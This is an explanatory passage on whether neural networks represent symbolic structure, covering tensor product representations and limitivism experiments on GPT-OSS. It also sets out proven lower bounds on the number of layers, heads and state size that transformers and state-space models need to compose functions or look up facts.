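Other researchers think that a network's arithmetic on continuous numbers and the rules it appears to follow can be a single process described in two ways. They reject the assumption, shared by both views so far, that approximating a function and following rules are alternatives.

### Marr's three levels

The idea builds on the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 argument that we can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what a correct answer would be. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the system represents its data, and the implementation level covers the physical parts. A pupil who adds in columns and a computer chip that adds in binary solve the same problem with different procedures and materials.

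Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that a formal system such as logic can be used at more than one level of analysis. Logic can define which conclusions are correct, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps someone takes to reach them. Behaviour that fits the rules of logic does not by itself establish that those rules are operating inside the head. The claim that a model "reasons symbolically" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could describe the model's conclusions or the steps that produce them.

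In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that symbolic rules describe a network's behavior approximately, while its lower-level equations describe it exactly. A rule of grammar or logic summarizes what those equations usually produce, much as Newton's laws summarize motions that relativity describes more accurately. Zubić and colleagues say that networks approximate functions, and Smolensky would add that symbolic rules approximate the network's behavior.

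In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky and Tal Linzen, call this position limitivism because it holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit without quite becoming them. They place it between eliminativism, which holds that theories of the mind can do without symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

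### Binding a word to its role

Limitivists have to explain how a list of numbers could hold a structure. Adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence is not enough, because "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" would have the same total. Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, treats a structure as a set of fillers (here, the words), each paired with a role (its position in the structure). Each filler and role has its own vector. Multiplying each number in a filler's vector by each number in its role's vector gives a grid that binds the two. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

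Suppose the vector for John is (3, 1), the girl is (1, 2), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Binding John to the subject role gives a grid with the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). The table leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

| Sentence | John's grid | The girl's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |
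| The girl loves John | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |

The sums differ, and anyone who knows the role vectors can recover the words from them. To find the subject of the first sentence, we multiply each row of the sum by the subject vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. The row (4, 2) gives 6 and the row (3, −1) gives 2. We then divide both by 2, which is the subject vector multiplied by itself in the same way, and get (3, 1), or John. The object vector gives (1, 2), the girl. If noise had turned the 4 into 4.2, the result for the subject would be (3.1, 1), which is slightly wrong but still much closer to John than to the girl, so choosing the nearest word would still give John.

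The word "John" has the same vector in both sentences, and its grid is one of the terms in the sum. The representation therefore has the kind of parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked.

### Symbols in the problem, not in the procedure

Griffiths and colleagues apply Marr's levels to the older dispute about human minds. Cognitive scientists had inferred that people think in symbols because they can combine known parts in new ways, produce an unlimited range of new sentences, and learn from few examples. Neural networks now show similar abilities. For example, a language model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination its training data is unlikely to have contained. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. In their view, symbolic systems describe the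 problem that people and networks solve, and neural networks increasingly explain how they solve it.

They add that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Standard training was not enough, even with perfectly systematic data. Networks did better with meta-learning, in which they practise on many small learning problems, each with its own examples and test questions. People are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they let knowledge of the world interfere with their judgments of whether an argument is logically valid.

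This argument removes a reason to believe in symbols at the algorithmic level, but it does not show that no symbols exist there. Griffiths and colleagues leave open when we should conclude that one kind of system implements another. Systems that solve the same problem may have little else in common. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell considers AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms.

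### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Tom McCoy, a Yale linguist who worked on both papers, and his co-authors on the 2026 study looked for symbols inside the networks. They wanted to know whether ordinary networks had learned to use tensor products in training without being designed to.

They began with small recurrent networks. Like SSMs, which the study did not include, these networks read from left to right into a state of fixed size. Each network learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. One half turned the list into a single vector, and the other half wrote the reversed list from that vector. The researchers then fitted an equation of Smolensky's form, plus a step that can stretch and rotate the result, to reproduce the vectors from the letters and their roles. They gave the second half of the network the equation's vectors in place of the real ones. When a letter's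 role was its position counted from both ends, the output was correct for at least 99.98 percent of test lists in each of ten runs. An equation that gave every letter the same role, and so ignored order, did badly.

The largest experiments used GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight language model, on six kinds of task, including short sums, syllogisms, running Python code and rewriting sentences. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for each problem at every layer with vectors from fitted equations. With the best choice of roles, the model's average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its original accuracy.

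A good imitation does not prove that the model uses the structure, so the researchers also edited the model's vectors. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's term for a 3 in that position and added the term for an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked about 98 percent of the time. Other edits moved a word, to make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. These worked well only if the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens, which suggests that GPT-OSS spreads information about structure across the input. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 percent.

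McCoy and colleagues see the failures as support for limitivism, since a true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit. Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model computes for the final full stop. The network reproduced 71 percent of the sentences word for word from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. It reproduced 96 percent from the fitted equation's vectors, although it had trained only on the real ones. They argue that the real vectors contain the structure in a noisy form and that the equation removes the noise.

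According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares the way large language models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, where a viewer sees only dots up close and sees the pattern after stepping back.

The study describes the vectors but not how the network produces them, and the researchers chose the roles themselves. A short program could do all six tasks perfectly, so the results may not carry over to less orderly uses of language. McCoy and colleagues also warn that a network could have structured vectors and still fail on new combinations, if it developed that structure only for combinations in its training data.

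### Why an approximation can have an algorithm's structure

Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives a mathematical reason why a network might approximate a function and also share the structure of an algorithm. Poggio starts from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the new content of a cell depends only on a few nearby symbols and the machine's current state. Writing out every cell at every step therefore breaks the computation into small connected parts, each with at most three inputs. If the computation is efficient, meaning that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of bits, the number of parts is also polynomial. Poggio calls such functions compositionally sparse. A few artificial neurons can replace each part,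 so a deep network of polynomial size can approximate the function to any desired accuracy.

Splitting a function into steps can greatly reduce the number of table cells needed to approximate it. Suppose the function multiplies eight numbers between 0 and 1. A single table that cuts each input into ten intervals needs 10⁸ cells, or 100 million. A network can instead multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one number remains. This takes seven multiplications, each with a table of 100 cells, for a total of 700 cells.

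Like the universal approximation theorems, this result is about which functions can be expressed, so it doesn't show how a particular trained model works. The number of layers needed may also grow with the size of the problem, while a given transformer has a fixed number. Poggio also adapts work by Eran Malach to show that for every such function, there is a dataset from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn it. But that dataset includes the result of every small part of the function, so it resembles a complete chain of thought more than a list of questions and answers.

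### The comparison with a computer chip

A digital computer also has two correct descriptions. Its transistors are analog devices, yet engineers describe the chip using 0s and 1s. Likewise, the two-unit network that computes a carry is a continuous function of the column's sum, and it also applies the rule that a column carries when its sum reaches 10. Which description we use depends on whether we are interested in the numbers or in what they stand for.

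The comparison is weaker for a language model as a whole. Engineers decide in advance which voltages count as 1, and they design chips so that the logical description almost never fails. Nobody designed GPT-OSS that way, and about one edit in ten to its supposed symbols did not have the expected effect.

### What would count against this view

One objection is that this view could fit any finding. If a model applies a rule correctly to new material, proponents can credit its symbols, and if it makes a mistake, they can say the symbols were only approximate. The view could also accommodate evidence that models compose in two ways, with and without a detectable intermediate value, though it did not predict this. McCoy and colleagues do not specify the limit in which networks approach a symbol system, which might involve more training, larger size, higher precision or less noise. A more general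 problem is that, with complete freedom in labelling its states, one could describe even a rock as running a program.

The objection is weaker when researchers specify the symbols before testing the model, because the description can then fail. For example, an equation that used only positions counted from the left was a poor description of networks that reversed lists, even though counting from the left is a sensible way to represent a list.

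The study's strictest test withholds some combinations of letter and position. The researchers fit the equation to lists that never have a C in third place, although the network itself has seen such lists, and then test it on lists that do. If the network binds letters to positions systematically, the vectors for "C" and "third" are enough to predict the new combination. If it stores "C in third place" as a single unit, the equation can do no better than chance. When a list has three withheld combinations, the leftover letters can fill the gaps in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so chance accuracy is one in six. McCoy and colleagues checked the test on networks whose internal structure they knew, and it succeeded only on those with systematic binding.

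Almost all the trained networks did much better than guessing, and so did GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where GPT-OSS may store each number in each position separately, or noise may hide a more systematic structure. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, arithmetic is the weakest case for the view, although it is one of the domains with the clearest symbolic rules.

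Researchers could test the limit itself by following a model through training or comparing similar models of different sizes. If limitivism is right, then as accuracy on a task rises, the fitted equation should match the model more closely, and edits to its symbols should work more often. Limitivism would be wrong about a model that learned to solve logic problems almost perfectly while the fit got worse and the edits stopped working, whatever roles the researchers tried.

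## What is proved about a single layer

The question about Chopin's father takes two look-ups, and a hand-built transformer can do them in two layers. Proofs show that one layer of either a transformer or an SSM is not enough once the lists of facts are long. The proofs use communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together. The facts in the prompt have to reach the token that gives the answer, and the size of the layer limits how much information can get there.

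### Faye, Grace and Xavier

Peng and colleagues set up a game for three players. Faye knows a function f and Grace knows a function g, each mapping the numbers 1 to n to numbers in the same range. Everyone knows x, and Xavier has to output f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send bits to Xavier but not to each other, so Faye never learns g(x). Grace can send as many bits as she likes, and the question is how many Faye must send.

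If she knew g(x), she would only have to send one value of f, which takes log₂ n bits. For n = 1,024 that is 10 bits. Since she doesn't, her message has to let Xavier find f(g(x)) for any of the 1,024 possible values of g(x). She can send the whole table of f, which takes 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits, or n log₂ n in general.

A counting argument shows that no shorter message always works. Each of the n inputs can have any of n outputs, so there are nⁿ possible functions f. If Faye sends B bits, with B less than n log₂ n, she has only 2ᴮ different messages, which is fewer than nⁿ. She must therefore send the same message for at least two functions, f and f′, which have different outputs for some input z. If g(x) = z, Xavier receives the same bits for both functions and gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. With n = 4, for example, there are 256 functions, so telling them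 apart takes 8 bits.

Peng and colleagues also prove how often Xavier must fail when f and g are random. Let R be the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short of n log₂ n. Spread over the n independent values of f, her message carries on average at most log₂ n − R/n bits about the value Xavier needs. He needs log₂ n bits to be certain of it, so he is R/n bits short. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts missing information into a minimum error rate, and Peng and colleagues derive from it that

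probability of a wrong answer ≥ R / (3n log₂ n)

Suppose n is 1,024 and Faye can send only 5,120 bits, half the table. The formula implies that Xavier errs at least one time in six. If she sends the first 512 values, he errs at most half the time, so the best possible error rate is between one in six and one in two. Peng and colleagues show that, in general, the formula's bound is within about a factor of three of an error rate the players can achieve.

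The formula never gives a minimum error above one third, even if Faye sends nothing. In that case Xavier can only guess, and he is wrong 1,023 times in 1,024. The ceiling comes from simplifying Fano's inequality. The unsimplified inequality gives a minimum error of about 40 percent in the half-table example.

### An attention layer as a message

To apply this to a transformer, Peng and colleagues show that one attention layer would let Faye get by with a short message. For the token that gives the answer, each of the layer's attention units, called heads, computes a weighted average, which amounts to a single fraction. In the attention example near the start, with each value already multiplied by its power of e, the fraction was

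(73.9 + 54.4 + 30) / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) ≈ 14.2

Suppose the first token belongs to Grace and the other two to Faye. Faye can send the sums 84.4 and 3.72 instead of her tokens. Grace can send 73.9 and 7.39, and Xavier can add the matching numbers and divide the first total by the second. Faye would still send only two numbers if she had 10,000 tokens.

In a real layer, each head returns a vector of d numbers, so Faye sends d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, her message has H(d + 1)p bits.

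The players can now use the layer to play the game. Grace writes the sentences that describe g, Faye writes those that describe f, and Xavier writes the question. Faye can compute the scores of her own tokens, because each score depends only on the token itself and on the token that asks about x, which everyone knows. If the layer composed every pair of functions correctly, Xavier would learn f(g(x)) from H(d + 1)p bits of Faye's. He needs n log₂ n, so the layer must fail on some functions whenever

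H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If f and g are random, the layer's error rate is at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p.

The theorem covers layers with any amount of computation after the attention step, since Xavier can compute anything from the numbers he receives. The proof does depend on splitting the sums into Faye's part and Grace's part. Peng and colleagues suggest that their argument might not apply to an attention layer that combines tokens by an operation in which, unlike addition, order or grouping matters.

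### Looking before knowing where to look

The layer fails because it computes all its weights at once, before g(x) is available. In the Chopin example, the question token contains "Frédéric", so it can give a high weight to the sentence about Frédéric's father, which also mentions Frédéric. But the sentence with the birthday is about Nicolas, and nothing in the question token matches that name. The layer cannot use the name it finds in the sentence about the father to find the sentence with the birthday.

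A single layer can still retrieve a blend of all the birthdays and leave the rest of the network to extract the right one. This works for a short list, but a blend of fixed size cannot preserve an unlimited number of dates. The two-layer network described earlier avoids the problem because g(x) is already available when its second layer searches.

One layer could also succeed if it scored pairs of sentences together. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) designed such an attention layer in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*. Its score depends on three tokens: the question token, an entry of g and an entry of f. The score is highest when the entry of g is the one for x and the entry of f is the one for g(x). A single such layer can compose two functions at constant size, but it takes longer to run than ordinary attention on long prompts.

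### The theorem for state-space models

In their 2025 paper, Zubić and colleagues apply the same game to a one-layer SSM. The prompt gives x, then lists g, then f, then asks the question. Grace computes the SSM's state after the list of g and sends it to Xavier, and the game doesn't count this message toward the total communication.

Faye has a harder task, because the effect of her tokens depends on a state she doesn't know. But the SSM's update rule is simple enough for her to summarize them. Each token multiplies the state by something and adds something, and both depend only on the token. Suppose the state is a single number h, one token halves it and adds 4, and the next doubles it and adds 1. Together they give

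2 × (0.5h + 4) + 1 = h + 9

so the pair amounts to "add 9", whatever h was. A list of any length reduces in the same way to one multiplication and one addition, a combination called an affine map. If the state has d numbers, the multiplier is a d × d matrix and the added part is a vector of d numbers. Faye therefore sends d² + d numbers, or (d² + d)p bits. Xavier applies her map to Grace's state, processes the question and reads off the answer.

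By the counting argument, a one-layer SSM must give some wrong answers whenever (d² + d)p is less than n log₂ n. The error rate for random f is again at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − (d² + d)p. The proof would work for any model whose update has this form. In their 2026 follow-up, Zubić and colleagues note that many SSM designs have such an update, and use the same summary of d² + d numbers to study deeper models.

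The last line of the 2025 proof contains a slip. It concludes that q, the probability that the layer answers correctly, is at most R / (3n log₂ n). Read literally, this means that a layer one bit short of the requirement would almost never be right, while a much smaller layer could be right up to a third of the time. The line should say that the error rate, 1 − q, is at least R / (3n log₂ n). The theorem states this correctly, so the slip does not affect the result.

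An SSM layer fails for a reason similar to the transformer's. When the layer reads the entry for Nicolas, its state may contain Nicolas, but it cannot use that to decide whether to keep the entry, because the multiplier and the added part depend only on the token. Older recurrent networks do not have this restriction. In the *Indexing* task, a model must return the i-th bit of a string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that when i comes before the bits, one small recurrent layer can do this, because it can compare each position with the stored i, but one small SSM layer cannot.

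The same difference appeared in training. A one-layer GRU, a common recurrent network, learned the task perfectly in all 20 runs, on strings of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits. A one-layer Mamba, an SSM, succeeded on 8-bit strings but failed in every run on longer ones.

### How large the lists must be

For a transformer layer with 96 heads, each returning 128 numbers of 16 bits, Faye's message has 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The quantity n log₂ n first exceeds this at n = 14,350, where the theorem starts to apply. The prompt would then contain 28,700 facts, half about g and half about f.

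For an SSM layer whose state has 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the message has 1,001,000 × 16 = 16,016,000 bits, and the theorem starts to apply at about 815,600 items, or 1.6 million facts. The table shows the minimum error rates for these two layers.

| Items (n) | Bits Faye needs (n log₂ n) | Minimum error, transformer layer | Minimum error, SSM layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 132,877 | none | none |
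| 20,000 | 285,754 | 10.2% | none |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 29.4% | none |
| 1,000,000 | 19,931,569 | 33.0% | 6.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 232,534,967 | 33.3% | 31.0% |

The SSM threshold is higher mainly because Faye's message includes a matrix of a million numbers, although the state holds only 1,000. If the prompt listed f before g, Faye could send just the 16,000-bit state after her list, and the same argument would apply to lists of about 1,500 items or more. The SSM would then have to store the whole of f before reaching the information that determines which entry matters.

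A reliable layer needs nearly all the bits in the full table of f. For an error rate of 1 percent, R can be at most 3 percent of n log₂ n, so the layer needs at least 97 percent of those bits.

These figures assume that f is random. If everyone in the list had the same birthday, Faye could send that birthday once. Peng and colleagues point out that for other kinds of functions, the entropy of f (roughly, the number of bits needed to describe it on average) replaces n log₂ n. For random yes-or-no functions, the entropy is n bits, so the theorem would apply to the same transformer layer only above 198,144 items.

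Real layers probably fail much earlier, because the game lets the players encode their functions however they like, while an attention layer can only form weighted sums. Peng and colleagues call their lemma "overly conservative" for this reason. Experiments by Kozachinskiy and colleagues are consistent with this. Their one-layer transformer with two heads never learned the task perfectly when the position came first, even on 8-bit strings, which are far too short for the bit count to rule out success. But they caution that a failure in training does not prove that a task is impossible.

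### A single look-up can already be too hard

The proof assumes that Xavier already knows g(x), so the function g hardly matters. As Peng and colleagues remark, the proof shows that the layer cannot evaluate f. They argue that the same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and then asks where Einstein was born, as long as the answer must appear at the last token.

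This is consistent with the earlier example, in which one attention layer looked up an entry in a table, because there the last token contained the item to look up. In the question about Einstein, the last token may be a question mark, which doesn't identify the person to look up. The *Indexing* results confirm that the position matters. One small transformer layer can return the i-th bit if i comes after the bits, in the token that gives the answer, but not if i comes first and the answer must appear in a separate token at the end.

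How the prompt stores each fact also matters. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) studies a prompt that lists pairs, each made of a key (such as a name) and a value (such as a date), followed by the key to look up. If the key and value in each pair share one position, a single attention head with vectors of four numbers can do the lookup. The construction places the N possible items around a circle and describes each by two coordinates. The attention score is highest when the listed key and the key to look up are the same point on the circle. The precision needs to grow only in proportion to log N.

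If each key and its value are in neighbouring positions, as they usually are in text, one layer needs far more capacity. Hampe and colleagues prove that the number of heads times the vector length times the precision must be at least (N log₂ N) / 3. The token that holds "1771" does not hold "Nicolas", so the layer cannot use the neighbouring name to give that token a high weight. One layer can still succeed if its vectors are about twice as long as the vocabulary, because it can then copy the whole prompt into the last token, where the feed-forward network can find the answer. Two layers can do the task with vectors of seven numbers. The first layer copies each key to the position of its value, and the second does the look-up.

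Hampe and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on lists of 100 key-value pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000 items. When each key shared a position with its value, models with vectors of 16 or 32 numbers got more than 99 percent right. With vectors of four numbers, they did no better than chance, although the construction shows that suitable weights exist. When keys and values were in neighbouring positions, accuracy was below 1 percent at every size they tried.

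A fact such as "Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771" takes up many tokens, so a small one-layer transformer would struggle to find the date even if the question named Nicolas.

### Can extra precision make up for a small layer?

In both theorems, precision counts as much as size, so a layer with one head could in principle meet the requirement by using extremely precise numbers. A single number with n log₂ n binary digits could encode the whole table of f.

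Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that this does not help a small layer, even if its numbers have infinitely many digits. They measure the variety of answers a formula can give instead of counting bits. For example, the rule "answer yes if the input is above a", where a can be any number, can answer no to both 1 and 2, yes to both, or yes only to 2. It can never answer yes only to 1, however many digits a has. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every pattern of answers, and here it is 1.

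The output of an attention layer is also a formula, and the numbers Faye sends can play the role of a. Suppose the layer composes functions correctly, and let f give either 1 or 2 for each of n inputs. Faye can hold any such f, and Grace's function can select any of the inputs, so the formula must be able to produce every pattern of 1s and 2s on the n inputs. Its VC dimension is therefore at least n. But a formula with few adjustable numbers and few arithmetic steps has a small VC dimension, even when the numbers are infinitely precise. An extremely long number could store f, but extracting the right digit takes many arithmetic steps.

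Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer can compose two functions on n items if its number of heads, its vector length and the size of the network that processes attention's output all grow more slowly than every power of n. Unlike the result of Peng and colleagues, this theorem requires a limit on the size of that network. It also describes only how the layer must grow, so it gives no specific threshold like 14,350 items. An earlier note, *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024), has a similar theorem.

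*Indexing* extends the method to SSMs. Kozachinskiy and colleagues treat Faye's affine map as the adjustable part of the formula and conclude that one small SSM layer cannot, at any precision, return the i-th bit of a string when i comes first. That task is a special case of composition in which x is 1, g(1) is i and f is the string of bits, so one small SSM layer cannot compose functions at any precision either.

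Precision matters for some tasks that a small layer can do. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) construct, for every p, a task that a one-layer transformer can do with p bits per number but not with p − 1. The tasks are based on checking whether two strings are equal. They criticise earlier bounds for treating precision as a technical detail.

### What more heads can do

The most recent results concern how the number of heads limits what a layer can compute. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that a layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) but not of k + 1 bits, even with unlimited vector length and precision.

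The case of one head and two bits takes only a few lines. The head's output decides between the answers "even" and "odd" according to the sign of a fraction whose denominator is always positive, so only the numerator N matters. Each token contains one bit, so N is a sum of a part that depends on the first bit, a part that depends on the second, and a constant. It follows that

N(0,0) + N(1,1) = N(0,1) + N(1,0)

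because both sides contain the same parts. For the answers to be right, N has to be zero or positive for 00 and 11, which have an even number of 1s, and negative for 01 and 10. The left side would then be at least zero and the right side negative, which is impossible.

For k heads, Rajaraman and colleagues multiply out the denominators and get a sum of terms that each involve at most k bits. With k + 1 bits, every term leaves out at least one bit, so the same kind of cancellation rules out a correct answer. The argument also shows that k heads cannot follow a chain of k + 1 look-ups in a version of the task that researchers use to study attention.

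One attention layer with 2ⁿ heads can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all such functions need on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads. Beyond a certain point, longer vectors or higher precision cannot replace missing heads, because any function that k heads can compute at all can be computed by k heads with limited vector length and precision. Their layer has no feed-forward network after attention, unlike a practical transformer. They cite a separate proof that even with such a network, a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot compute parity for strings of every length.

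## What is proved about many layers and written steps

The one-layer proofs do not apply to deeper models. The hand-built transformer that composes two functions uses only two layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for multiple layers. Researchers count rounds of communication as well as bits to find out how many layers a longer chain of look-ups needs.

### Pointer chasing

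Since 1982, computer scientists have studied such chains through a problem called pointer chasing. Alice knows a function A and Bob knows a function B, each mapping the numbers 1 to 1,024 to numbers in the same range, and they want to compute A(B(A(1))). They can do this with three 10-bit messages. Alice sends A(1), Bob applies B and sends back the result, and Alice applies A to that and announces the answer.

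If Alice and Bob may send only two messages, Bob has to announce the answer, so Alice must tell him everything he needs before she knows which value he will reach. She is in Faye's position, and the only message that always works is her whole table of 10,240 bits.

The same thing happens in longer chains. Zubić and colleagues (2026) use a theorem by Mao and others (2025). If Alice and Bob have one message too few for a chain of K look-ups in tables of n entries, they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to n/K, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time. A layer of a sequence model corresponds to a round of messages, so a model with too few layers for a chain must be larger to compensate.

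### Masked transformers

Language models use masked transformers, in which each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. Such a model can apply a series of functions using fewer layers than look-ups. Suppose the prompt lists eight functions in reverse, from f₈ to f₁, and then gives x. In the first layer, the entry "f₁: 1 → 3" can read the earlier entry "f₂: 3 → 2" and so hold the result of two steps. After the second layer it can hold the result of four steps, and after the third, the result of all eight. The last token then needs one more layer to look up x, for a total of four.

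Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied a version of the task that blocks this shortcut. Each step after the first depends on the value so far and on a number that appears only in the question. A similar question would be "Who is the second child of the third child of Anna's eldest?" The entry for Anna's eldest comes before the question, so it cannot indicate that the third child is the one that matters.

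Chen and colleagues proved that a masked transformer with L layers cannot do L steps of this task if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where H is the number of heads, d the numbers per head, p the precision and n the number of tokens in the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a model whose size grows only as a power of log n is enough.

The proof treats the parts of the prompt as players in a line, with the longest tables first. A token's vector does not change when a later token reads from it, so these early players keep no record of the requests they have answered. Chen and colleagues show, layer by layer, that many different versions of the early tables produce the same messages. After L layers, at least two versions with different answers remain, and the last token gives the same output for both.

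Without the mask, every token can attend to the question, so the shortcut works again and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of L. The theorem therefore shows that the mask itself increases the number of layers needed.

The formula gives no useful threshold for real models. For the layer with 96 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits, Hdp is 196,608. The theorem would apply to a two-layer model of that size only if the prompt had more than 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. It does show that, for any fixed number of layers, the model's size must grow as some power of the prompt's length. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, call it the only strong lower bound for masked transformers with many layers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues report that nobody has a bound for deep transformers with unlimited precision.

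### State-space models with many layers

Zubić and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the corresponding results for SSMs. The prompt first gives x and then lists the functions in the order in which the model must apply them. The lower bound comes from a game in which each of K players holds the table of one function. Each round stands for one layer, and in it every player sends all later players the d² + d numbers that summarize their table's effect on that layer's state. If Alice takes over the odd-numbered players and Bob the even-numbered ones, the game becomes pointer chasing, and L layers give them only L + 1 messages. An L-layer SSM can therefore compose L + 3 functions on n items only if d²p is at least proportional to n/L³. With the number of layers and the precision p fixed, the lower bound on the state length d grows tenfold when the number of items grows a hundredfold.

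Many practical SSMs use diagonal matrices, which multiply each number in the state separately. The summary then has only 2d numbers, so the same argument gives a stricter requirement, with dp in place of d²p.

With slightly more layers, a small SSM can do the task exactly. Zubić and colleagues construct one that composes K functions with K + 1 layers and a single number per state, stored in about log₂ n bits. The table shows its steps on the functions from the earlier two-layer transformer, where x = 1, g(1) = 3 and f(3) = 2.

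| Entry read | State of layer 1 | State of layer 2 | State of layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g: 1 → 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| g: 2 → 1, 3 → 4, 4 → 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| f: 1 → 4, 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| f: 3 → 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| f: 4 → 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

While the model reads g, layer 1 passes on only the entry at position 1, which is 3, and replaces the others with 0. Layer 2 adds up what it receives and gets 3. Layers 2 and 3 then do the same with f. The design works because a layer's output, unlike its update, can depend on what its state contains, and the output is the next layer's input.

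Zubić and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that no fixed number of layers would let an SSM compose chains of every length. The 2026 lower bound supports that conjecture for separate tables listed in order. But the one-layer theorem behind the 2025 paper's claim about symbolic reasoning concerns two functions in this same order, and three layers with one number each compose those without error. The output step of the three-layer construction needs an exact comparison, which a design such as Mamba may not be able to make.

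### When the question comes last

The order of the prompt matters more for an SSM than for a transformer. In the construction above, x comes first, so the model can discard every entry that does not match. If the question comes after the facts, as it often does, the model has to keep every fact. An SSM with 64 layers, each with a state of 1,000 16-bit numbers, can store at most 1,024,000 bits. If it reads a bit string longer than that and only then receives the position of the bit to return, it must sometimes be wrong, by the same counting argument as for Faye's message.

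Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved in *Indexing* that unlimited precision does not remove this limit. Their theorem covers any fixed number of layers whose size grows more slowly than every power of the string's length. It applies the reasoning of their one-layer proof to the few numbers kept after reading the string. The table gives the number of small layers each design needs. Linear attention omits the softmax and needs less computation, and a masked layer of it can keep running totals of fixed size instead of every earlier token.

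| Design | Position comes first | Position comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, masked or not | 2 | 1 |
| Linear attention, unmasked | 2 | 2 |
| Linear attention, masked | 2 | no fixed number is enough |
| SSM | 2 | no fixed number is enough |
| Older recurrent network | 1 | no fixed number is enough |

Two SSM layers handle the first column much as in the composition example. The first layer copies the position to every later token by addition. Its output step keeps the bit at that position and turns the rest into 0, and the second layer adds up the results.

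Training failed at much shorter lengths than the counting proof implies. When the position came last, recurrent networks, masked linear attention and Mamba, with up to four layers, all learned the task for strings of 8 bits, but every run failed at 64 bits. A state of 16 numbers, the width Kozachinskiy and colleagues used, can hold 64 bits if each number stores four. The failures therefore show only that training did not find a solution, and the proof explains only why the task would get harder with length.

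One remedy is to combine the two designs in a hybrid model. Kimi K3, Gemma 3 and several other recent models use blocks of one full attention layer and several layers that need less computation because they carry a fixed-size state or read only part of the prompt. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, prove that a single such block must still grow at least in proportion to √n to compose two functions on n items. The attention layer can make one look-up, but the later layers cannot make a second one in the prompt. In some newer hybrids, these layers can also read the few tokens that the attention layer scored highest, but this does not change the bound.

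Eitan and colleagues' own block finds the highest-scoring earlier tokens, then the highest-scoring earlier tokens of each of those, and so on for m hops. The layers that use less computation can read every token it has reached. A block of fixed width and depth can then compose m functions, but for m + 1 functions its size must again grow as a power of n. In training with one to four hops, these blocks were nearly perfect on chains of up to m functions and struggled with longer ones, while the existing hybrids struggled with anything beyond a single function. Deployed models stack many blocks, so the limit on one block does not apply to the whole model, but a model may use a computationally intensive attention layer for each look-up.

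### Tracking five objects

The results so far concern large tables, but others concern long sequences of very simple steps. Suppose a ball lies under the first of five cups, and a text lists three swaps: first and third, then third and fifth, then second and fourth. The ball moves to the third place, then to the fifth, and stays there. If the first two swaps came in the opposite order, the ball would end up in the third place.

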